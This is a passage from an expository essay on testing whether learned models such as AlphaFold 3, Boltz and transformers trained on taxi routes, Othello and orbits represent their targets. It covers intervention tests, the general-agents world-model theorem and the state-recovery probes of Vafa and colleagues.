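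Bas van Fraassen proposed a different explanation of success: science discards the theories that fail. Jarrett Leplin replied that strict qualifying rounds explain why Wimbledon finalists in general are good, but not what makes these particular players good. Similarly, the training process explains how researchers came to have an accurate network, but not what makes that network accurate. Leplin's distinction is sound, but something other than representing the target's mechanism could make the network accurate. Kepler's rule, for example, works because distance determines the length of the year among planets of one star. The no-miracles argument gives us reason to believe in that relation, but not to think that mass is irrelevant.

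It is also hard to tell which parts of a model are responsible for its accurate predictions. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. One of his starting assumptions came from the Titius-Bode law, a numerical pattern that puts the next planet after Uranus almost 39 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but Neptune is only 30 times as far.

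### The theorem on general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent needs information about its environment to achieve a certain kind of success. The proof applies to environments with finitely many states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent can see the whole state and always has at least two actions available, and every state is reachable from every other. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities, so a world model includes how the states change as well as the states themselves.

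The agent has to be competent at a wide range of goals. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an investigator can then calculate an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

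$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, an investigator offers the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a switch opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent's first action must commit it to one of two goals: the door opens at most $r$ times in ten presses, or it opens more than $r$ times. The best possible agent commits to whichever is more likely. As the investigator raises $r$ from zero, this agent changes to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches 3, which happens only if the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred presses, it changes at 30, which narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306. An imperfect agent may change too early or too late, so its choices give a wider range.

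The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it puts the estimate within 0.07 of a true probability of 0.3. For a true probability of 0.01, it allows an error of 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's condition even if its choices implied that a one-in-a-hundred accident never happened.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the condition by failing completely at some goals. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, as long as the agents did well on average at long goals.

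The theorem does not cover a network that only makes forecasts, because such a network has no goals to choose between. It also does not cover an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. In their title, "contain" means that the information can be worked out from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, although Li and colleagues would not count it as one.

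*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, its choices must still reveal the environment's probabilities. Cifuentes attributes this to the goals, which concern true states that the agent can reach without noticing. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could be optimal without this information. Learned models are often judged only on what is observed, since researchers score them against measurements, as with the uncorrected rain gauges.

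*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether any realistic agent is competent at so many goals. It proves that a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone must fall below any fixed standard once goals become long enough. This doesn't refute the theorem, which requires competence only for goals up to some length $n$. But the requirement gets harder to meet as $n$ grows, and the theorem's estimates are most accurate when $n$ is large.

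Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent one transition at a time. In their experiments with goals of length 100, their bound on the error was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem. In a maze with 625 positions, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones. However, their method for choosing which transitions to certify requires the true probabilities or good estimates of them, so it can't be used to check whether an agent is right about something nobody has measured. They also prove that when an agent performs badly at a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

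### When success is stronger evidence

By Bayes's theorem, accurate prediction is strong evidence that a model represents its target correctly if an incorrect model would probably have failed the same test. Several features of a test make an incorrect model more likely to fail it.

Accurate predictions are stronger evidence for a model when the test cases are independent of its training data. In the CASP14 competition in 2020, entrants predicted the shapes of proteins whose structures were not yet public, so AlphaFold2 can't have memorised them. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom, and the runner-up's was 2.8. But many proteins have evolutionary relatives with known structures, which AlphaFold2 uses, so the result is weaker evidence about proteins unlike any in its training data.

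New test cases help to distinguish rival models only if they differ from the old ones in a way that makes the models' predictions disagree. Another planet orbiting the Sun would be a new case for Kepler's rule, but it would not test the rule's omission of the star's mass. Testing that would require a planet orbiting a star with a different mass.

Precision can sometimes make up for a lack of novelty. The derivation of $T^2 = a^3/M$ treated the star as fixed, but a star and its planet both move around their common centre of mass, so Newton's law gives $T^2 = a^3/(M+m)$. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so Kepler's rule makes its twelve-year orbit about two days too long. An astronomer with exact enough measurements could detect the difference using only data from the Solar System. Both formulas would pass a test that allowed errors of 1%.

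Variety matters because a single kind of success requires little information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies agents that pursue one fixed reward in an environment about which an observer knows nothing beforehand. It proves that learning the best policy gives the observer exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, although the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. The policy identifies the best action in each state but very little else about the environment.

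A model's predictions should also be tested under varied conditions, as the history of Newton's law of gravity shows. The law's successful prediction of Neptune was novel and fairly precise, but it concerned planets far from the Sun, where gravity is weak. In 1859, Le Verrier found that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's law predicted, and he again proposed unseen matter as the cause. Astronomers spent decades looking for Vulcan, a supposed planet inside Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy by replacing Newton's law.

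## Change the system and check the model's response

A biochemist can swap one amino acid in a protein for another and measure what happens, and a modeller can make the same swap in a model's input within seconds. Other systems are harder to change; nobody can make the Sun heavier, for example, to see how its planets respond.

Let $x$ describe the original system and $x'$ the altered one, let $y$ and $y'$ be the measured results, and let $f$ be the model. An intervention test compares two differences:

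$$f(x') - f(x) \quad\text{with}\quad y' - y$$

It isn't enough to score $f(x')$ against $y'$. Suppose a mutation shifts part of a protein by 1 ångström and the model returns the old structure unchanged. Its error is only 1 ångström, which many studies would count as accurate, yet it has missed the entire response. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a change whose effect on the target is known, preferably from measurement and otherwise from well-tested theory.
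2. Check that the model is right about the unaltered system. If it isn't, its answer for the altered one is hard to interpret.
3. Change only that one thing, and repeat the runs to see how much the output varies anyway.
4. Write down the expected direction and size of the response, and how far off the model may be, before running it.
5. Compare the model's response with the expected one.

### Choosing a change that separates two explanations

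Drug designers want to know where a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in a protein. Co-folding models take the protein's amino-acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure and jointly predict the positions of the atoms in both. A model might place a ligand correctly because it has learned how atoms attract and obstruct one another, or because it has matched the protein to similar ones in its training data and reproduced where their ligands sit. A good test removes the physical reason for binding but keeps the protein similar to those in the training data, because the two explanations then lead to different predictions.

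Some changes can't distinguish a model that represents its target system correctly from one that has memorised its training data. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) tested Boltz-2, a co-folding model, on an enzyme with two pockets. Given one ligand, the model put it in the main pocket 99.97% of the time. When Hasyim added a second drug that occupies the main pocket, the model put the first ligand in the other pocket 99.99% of the time, which agrees with experiment. But the training data contained crystal structures with ligands in these positions, so a model that had only memorised them would have given the same result.

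A control can also help show how much one part of a model's training contributed to its score. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a language model to predict protein structures and answer questions about what proteins do. It scored 0.683 out of 1 at predicting proteins' functions, while a matched model without the structure training scored 0.638.

### Binding sites emptied, filled and inverted

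In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured position without the binding site's location as input. The previous best was 38%.

Their first case was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They found the eleven residues (amino acids in the protein's chain) whose side chains touch the ATP and replaced all of them in three different ways. They also simulated the atoms' motion with a standard physical force field to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

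| Version of CDK2 | The eleven residues | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | 61% | ATP in roughly the right position, with errors from 0.2 to 2.2 ångströms |
| Emptied | All glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All four keep ATP in the same binding position |
| Filled | All phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two leave ATP entirely inside the pocket; two shift it but still favour the pocket |
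| Inverted | Each replaced by one of very different size and polarity | 0% | ATP stays in the pocket, in much the same position |

The filled and inverted pockets are much stronger evidence against the models than the emptied pocket. In the emptied pocket, ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocks its way in, so it stayed bound for 42% of the time in the simulation. Several predictions for the filled and inverted pockets had overlapping atoms, which is impossible whether or not ATP binds. The models did respond to some of the new chemistry. In the inverted pocket, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked part of the ATP against a newly introduced tryptophan, which is a sensible contact, although ATP should not have been in that pocket.

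The models had trained on the complex of CDK2 and ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, an enzyme that relays growth signals, with an inhibitor bound to it. None of the four models had trained on that structure. Three placed the inhibitor correctly in the original protein and kept it in nearly the same position after every alteration. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced it in the original, so its predictions for the altered versions are not very informative. The models can't have recalled that particular MEK1 complex, but they may have recalled similar ones, because the inhibitor sits where ATP normally binds and the training data contain many proteins with ATP in such a site.

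They then altered the binding sites of 285 complexes from a 2016 test set and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand in its original position in 78% of cases before any alteration and in 42% to 52% afterwards, depending on the alteration. Very roughly, it kept the ligand in place in 54% to 67% of the cases it had originally got right and moved it in the rest. Its training data extend to September 2021, so they probably included most of these proteins.

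### The size of the expected response

The team also altered ligands. Glucose binds to one enzyme through its five alcohol groups, so capping these with methyl groups, one at a time, should drive it out of the binding pocket. Chai-1 moved the sugar out completely after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the sugar was bound 91% of the time with no methyl groups, 81% with one, and 6% with two. AlphaFold 3 fits the simulation better, because it hardly moved the sugar at first and then gradually moved it out, although the sugar stayed nearby. Boltz-1 left the sugar close to its original site even with all five alcohol groups capped.

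In another test, they replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. With one positive charge, none of the models moved the ligand much, although it was never in its original position in the simulation. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket, while the other two models hardly responded.

These results show that the models do not always respond correctly to changes in a binding site or ligand. The models may still have learned some physics, since some predictions moved in the right direction.

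### Objections to the test

Nobody made the altered proteins and measured whether the ligands still bound. The simulations provide some evidence for CDK2 and the glucose-binding enzyme, but a simulation is also a model and can be wrong. In the simulations, ATP stayed bound to unaltered CDK2 only 61% of the time. An error of that kind would matter when comparing 61% with 42%, but it is unlikely to explain a fall to zero.

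For the 285 complexes, the expected response is based on chemical reasoning. Some ligands would probably still bind after their pockets were emptied, so the correct share of unchanged positions isn't zero. But filling a pocket should dislodge many more ligands than emptying it, as the CDK2 simulation suggests. AlphaFold 3's figures for the three alterations were all within ten percentage points of one another. Such similar figures are hard to explain if the model was responding mainly to the contacts between ligand and protein, even though nobody knows exactly how many ligands should have left.

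The altered proteins are also unnatural. No organism is likely to have a binding site lined with eleven phenylalanines, and a protein with that many changes might not fold properly. Someone who only wants to place ligands in natural proteins can reasonably give these failures little weight. But the failures do count against a claim that a model has learned the physics of binding, because the physics also applies to unnatural proteins. Tests with extreme alterations don't show how a model handles a single mutation, however.

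A third objection is that a co-folding model always outputs a position for the ligand, so its output can't directly show that the ligand doesn't bind. For that reason, it is unfair to count every ligand left in a ruined pocket as a failure of physics. But overlapping atoms are still errors, and the models could have placed the ligand anywhere on the protein's surface or given its position a low confidence score.

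Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence can indicate that a molecule does not bind. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, they used laboratory results for molecules that a conventional docking program had suggested for three proteins. Many of the molecules did not bind. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen binder scores higher than a randomly chosen non-binder, so guessing would give 50%.

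| Score | σ₂ receptor | AmpC enzyme | Dopamine D4 receptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3's confidence in the ligand's position | 56% | 61% | 46% |
| Boltz-2's predicted binding strength | 84% | 68% | about 71% |
| Docking program's energy score | 79% | 77% | about 71% |

AlphaFold 3's confidence is a poor substitute for a prediction of binding strength. Boltz-2 has a separate output for binding strength, so the altered pockets would be a fairer test of that model. However, *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found that this output separated binders from non-binders better when the binders resembled molecules in Boltz-2's training data.

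### Single mutations with measured effects

Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, avoided all three objections by collecting 6,967 pairs of original and mutant proteins that differ by one amino acid, with X-ray structures of both. The mutants are real proteins, and the comparison doesn't require a ligand to bind.

Two crystals of the same protein never give exactly the same structure, so the team needed to know how much of each difference came from the mutation. They used only proteins whose original form had at least five structures, and calculated

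$$\tilde D = \frac{\text{average difference between mutant and original structures}}{\text{average difference among the original structures}}$$

for the neighbourhood of each residue. A value of 1 means that the mutant differs from the originals no more than they differ from one another. The average at the mutated residue was about 2.

Before this correction, the changes that AlphaFold 3 predicted had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones. However, flexible parts of a protein vary a lot in any set of structures, and the variation among the original structures, which contains no information about the mutation, predicted the measured changes about equally well. After the correction, the correlation was 0.55, and for the mutations with the largest effects it was only about 0.2.

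Restricting a comparison to large effects can by itself lower a correlation. But Liu and colleagues also calculated the change in water-exposed area around each mutation, and its correlation with the structural change stayed near 0.6 in the same cases. This measure can't replace AlphaFold 3, because calculating it requires the mutant's structure. AlphaFold 3 also did worse on mutants whose exact sequences were absent from its training data. The evidence supports the limited claim that AlphaFold 3's predictions contain some information about how a protein responds to a mutation, but are least reliable when the response is large.

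### Mutating much of the sequence

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in each of 200 proteins, choosing substitutions that should disrupt the structure. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins, on average, as it had for the originals. The results were similar for proteins with and without relatives in the training data.

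They also tested 15 proteins that can switch between two folds, mutating the regions known to control the switch. Again, the predictions hardly changed until about 40% of the residues had been replaced.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't verify the effects of their mutations experimentally. A badly disrupted protein might also have no stable fold, and so no single correct structure to predict. AlphaFold 3's confidence should then have dropped sharply, but with 20% of the residues replaced, its average score was 0.62, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a confident prediction. The study is good evidence that AlphaFold 3 is insensitive to large changes in sequence, but weaker evidence about how it should have responded in each case.

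This insensitivity may come partly from the model's other inputs. Besides the protein's own sequence, AlphaFold 3 receives an alignment of related natural sequences found by a database search. Masters and colleagues point out that a search with a mutated sequence will very likely find the same related sequences as before. Much of the input would therefore still have described the original protein.

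Results from ESMFold, which uses no alignment, fit this explanation. Its predictions departed from the original structures much sooner, mostly between 20% and 40% replacement. But ESMFold was also trained differently, and its new structures may be just as wrong as the unchanged ones from AlphaFold 3. Removing the alignment from AlphaFold wouldn't settle the matter, because its accuracy then collapses even on unmutated proteins, so it would fail the second step of the procedure. An investigator could instead make the same substitutions in every aligned sequence and see whether the predicted structure changes. The cause matters for claims about what the network itself has learned, but it makes little difference to someone using AlphaFold 3 to study mutations, since the complete system fails to predict the response either way.

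### New ligands for a familiar protein

The models did better in the main test by Kim and colleagues. The team had determined the previously unreleased structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. The data for 489 of these were good enough to judge a prediction. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and the docking program placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate on ligands unlike any in its training data as on more familiar ones.

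This result strongly supports using AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 to place new ligands in Mac1. It supports broader claims less well, because the models' training data could have included up to 326 earlier Mac1 structures from the same group, and most of the new ligands belonged to four chemical families. It also doesn't conflict with the results for altered pockets. Every ligand in this test bound to an intact pocket. Learned information about where ligands usually sit in Mac1 would therefore improve predictions here but cause errors when the pocket is ruined.

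The test also works as an intervention, because the protein's sequence stayed the same while the ligand changed, and the team measured how both parts of the complex responded. In 19 cases the ligand came with a twist in the protein's backbone, and in 20 it came with the opening of a large loop. AlphaFold 3 predicted four of the twists and none of the openings. It also predicted eight twists that didn't occur. Contacts between neighbouring molecules in the crystal may have caused some of the real changes, so not every missed change is necessarily a model error. But AlphaFold 3 often placed a ligand correctly while getting the shape of the protein around it wrong, so a correct ligand position is poor evidence that a model has captured how the protein adapts to the ligand.

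### Newer versions

Boltz-2 succeeded Boltz-1 and was trained on more data. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) compared it with Boltz-1x, a version of the older model, in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. They tested both on 253 complexes of receptors that many drugs target. Boltz-2 was more accurate overall, but the improvement was mostly on the 73 complexes in its new training data. On the other 180, the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the team work for Schrödinger, which sells physics-based software for the same task, but comparing two versions of Boltz doesn't obviously favor that software.

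Studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Masters and colleagues found that models placed ligands in pockets where they didn't belong. In the receptor study, the older model often placed ligands that bind elsewhere in the usual pocket. Its confidence score for the contact between protein and ligand was consistently below 0.80 in these cases, so the score could have warned a user of the error. AlphaFold 3's confidence, however, was a poor guide to whether a molecule binds at all.

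The MEK1 test is also harder to repeat on later models. The structure that Masters and colleagues used is older than Boltz-2's training cutoff, and Hasyim thinks the model has probably memorised it. Testing Boltz-2 on an unfamiliar complex requires a structure newer than that cutoff. Hasyim suggests, as future work, measuring how Boltz-2 responds to mutations in a binding pocket.

Hasyim did study another change with a measured effect. EF-Tu is a bacterial protein that helps build other proteins. It is compact when it carries the molecule GTP and opens when it carries GDP, which has one fewer phosphate group. With a close substitute for GTP, Boltz-2 reproduced the compact form to within about 1 ångström. With GDP, a loop beside the molecule moved, as it should, but the protein as a whole stayed compact, and the open form had a probability of only 0.0009%.

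Boltz-2's training data included a crystal structure of the open form, but this was not enough for the model to respond correctly. Hasyim calculated that the open structures Boltz-2 occasionally generated had energies only slightly less favourable than those of the closed ones. The model could produce a realistic open structure, but it did so far too rarely.

*Boltz-Perturb* makes a similar case for ligands that Boltz-2 puts in the wrong position. When the researchers supplied the true coordinates partway through the model's calculation, they found evidence that the model already encoded the correct position but rarely reached it from a random start. If so, a wrong output shows that Boltz-2 fails in normal use, but it doesn't show that the network lacks information about the correct answer.

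## Test whether the model follows the target's states and laws

A taxi can reach the same corner of Manhattan by many routes, and the streets it can take from there don't depend on how it arrived. A model that predicts taxi routes should therefore allow the same continuations after each of those routes. An investigator can check this using only the model's outputs.

### Same state, same continuations

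Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed such a test for systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. The test rests on a theorem from the late 1950s by John Myhill and Anil Nerode. According to the theorem, sequences that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations. If the description of the system has no redundant states, any two different states also differ in at least one continuation they allow.

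That continuation may be very long, so checking only the next step can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full. To tell whether a column holds three discs or five, an investigator would have to drop in 996 more.

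They prove that a model whose next-step predictions were right in every state would have recovered the whole system. The Connect 4 program shows that being *nearly* always right about the next step does not mean having nearly recovered it. Their test therefore looks at longer continuations:

1. Count a continuation as allowed by the model if every step in it gets a probability above some threshold, such as 1%.
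2. To test *compression*, choose a state and two sequences that lead to it. Sample continuations that the model allows after one sequence, and check that it allows them after the other.
3. To test *distinction*, choose two different states and a sequence leading to each. Find the shortest continuations that are possible from the first state but not from the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also allows after the first sequence only. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that really do distinguish the states.

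### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues turned records of New York taxi rides into sequences, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths under simulated traffic, and random walks. The networks had between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

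The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from their internal activity more than 90% of the time. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time.

The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

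| | Shortest paths | Simulated traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

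They also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even for the random-walk network, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. So occasional random errors by a model with the right map would not explain the network's mistakes.

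The training data partly explains some of the low scores. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give a low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would score lower on distinction recall even with a perfect map. In the traffic data, a taxi's earlier turns also carry information about traffic that could legitimately affect the prediction. But neither effect explains the compression score of 0.10 for shortest paths, because the shortest route from a corner to the destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached that corner.

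The random-walk network gives the fairest test. Its compression score of 0.50 is less bad than it looks, because the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted a single mismatch as a failure. When they considered only the next turn, the network scored 100%.

Longer training helps too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one. Compression rose to 0.65, and 85% of routes were valid with 75% detours. Training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn raised compression to 0.71 and valid routes to 95%.

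Their other results suggest that compression is an unreliable guide to how well a network handles detours, so anyone who cares about detours should test them directly. A network trained to predict several turns ahead had a compression score of 0.64 but matched the best network on detours. Another scored only 0.32 but did slightly better on detours than the standard network.

Vafa and colleagues also tested two existing networks that play Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. The network trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00, while the one trained on artificial games scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones, only 5% of the championship-trained network's games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the other network's. Championship players avoid most of the positions the rules allow, so their games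 contain much less evidence about the rules in unusual positions.

A network can also learn a system's rules well enough that people can extract them exactly. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers to judge which actions were possible in five planning problems, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. They derived each action's preconditions and effects from the trained networks and gave them to an ordinary planning program. In four of the problems, the resulting plans always worked for starting positions and goals that were not in the training data. In the fifth, a maze, about 98% of the plans worked.

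These networks had more help in training than the taxi networks. Every action was labeled as possible or impossible, and extra actions revealed the starting state and parts of the final one. Standard transformers also failed on longer sequences, classifying as few as 24% of them correctly in the block-stacking problem, although the rules extracted from the same networks were right. The extraction combined each network's answers over many short sequences, which can average out individual errors. So extracting correct rules from a network doesn't show that the network applies them reliably.

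### Learning something new about a state

Compression and distinction test a network on the task it was trained for. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues proposed the inductive bias probe, which instead gives the network something new to learn. The lookup table for noughts and crosses would fail this test because it stores each sequence of moves separately.

The investigator chooses the states and randomly labels each one 0 or 1. They then train the network further on a small set of sequences with these labels and have it predict the labels of other sequences. They repeat this many times, each time starting from the original network with new random labels. They check only which sequences the network treats alike, not whether each prediction is correct, because a few examples may not determine the label of a state they don't include.

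Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the network's prediction for sequence $x$ after training on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the state that $x$ leads to. The two scores are the inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) and towards distinguishing state (D-IB):

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big]$$

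Suppose sequences $x_1$ and $x_2$ lead to state A, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ lead to state B. The invented predictions below come from four rounds of the test, one for each way of labelling the two states.

| Round | Label of A | Label of B | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

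Each round has two pairs of sequences from the same state, $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$. Their predictions match in six of the eight cases, so R-IB is 0.75. Each round also has four pairs from different states. Their predictions match in 12 of the 16 cases (all four in rounds 1 and 4, and two each in rounds 2 and 3), so D-IB is $1 - 12/16 = 0.25$.

A perfect learner would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only 0.5, because A and B have the same label in half the rounds. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect. If 0 is the score for guessing on R-IB and for giving every sequence the same label on D-IB, the learner in the table scores 0.5 on both. Neither score means much alone, because a network that always predicts 1 gets a perfect R-IB without distinguishing any states, and one that guesses at random gets a perfect D-IB.

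### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues used this approach to test whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star between half and five times the Sun's mass. Because the stars' masses varied, the data contained evidence of how a star's mass affects an orbit, which a table of the Sun's planets would not. They converted the planets' positions into 20 billion tokens, the units a transformer reads and predicts, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next one.

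The network's predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The predictions stayed accurate when the network used its own earlier predictions as input. After 100 such steps, the average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

For the probe, the researchers made 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

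They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. They ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on each of five random samples of its predictions. Each sample produced a different, wrong formula, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ or $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance $r$. When the researchers gave the true states to a very simple predictor, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

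The changing formulas are better evidence that the predictions followed no simple law than that the network contained five laws of gravity. The samples came from the same set of test systems, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when no good one exists.

Another possible objection is that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two correct forces from each test orbit in the further training, so the network could learn the effect of the masses. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The repeat produced $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong, although the force does grow with one of the masses and shrink with distance.

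### Othello boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. At least 99% of each network's top-ranked moves were legal. The table compares these networks with untrained ones, which began the probe with random weights. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that process a game one move at a time and keep a running summary of it. The two Mamba networks are newer and also keep a summary, whereas a transformer can access every earlier move.

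| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The untrained RNN's D-IB of 0.99 is not impressive, because its low R-IB shows that it was close to guessing. Learning to predict moves made four of the five networks better at respecting states (R-IB), but made all five worse at distinguishing them (D-IB). The transformer's R-IB did not improve, and its D-IB fell a lot.

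But learning to predict moves did help the transformer with some new tasks. When the researchers trained it to say which player had more discs on the board, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an untrained transformer. The probe's scores depend on how many examples the network receives. When the number rose from ten to 500, the trained transformer's score for respecting states fell from 0.86 to 0.58, while its score for distinguishing them rose from 0.36 to 0.85. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing networks under identical conditions, and an untrained network's scores matter as much as a trained one's.

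The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards when both had the same legal next moves. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves, and the other four networks showed a similar gap. When the researchers trained a network to produce the whole board, its boards often had discs in the wrong places but exactly the right legal moves.

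This makes sense given how the networks were trained. Predicting a legal move requires only enough information about the board to work out which moves are legal, and a transformer can work that out again each turn from the full list of moves played. The training may also explain why the earlier Othello network trained on artificial games passed the compression and distinction tests so easily. Those tests concern continuations of the game, which the network learned to predict. They don't measure which features of the board it would use to learn something else.

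### How the network receives positions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed largely because of its design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network started with a random list of numbers for each token. These lists didn't reflect the order of the bins, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001.

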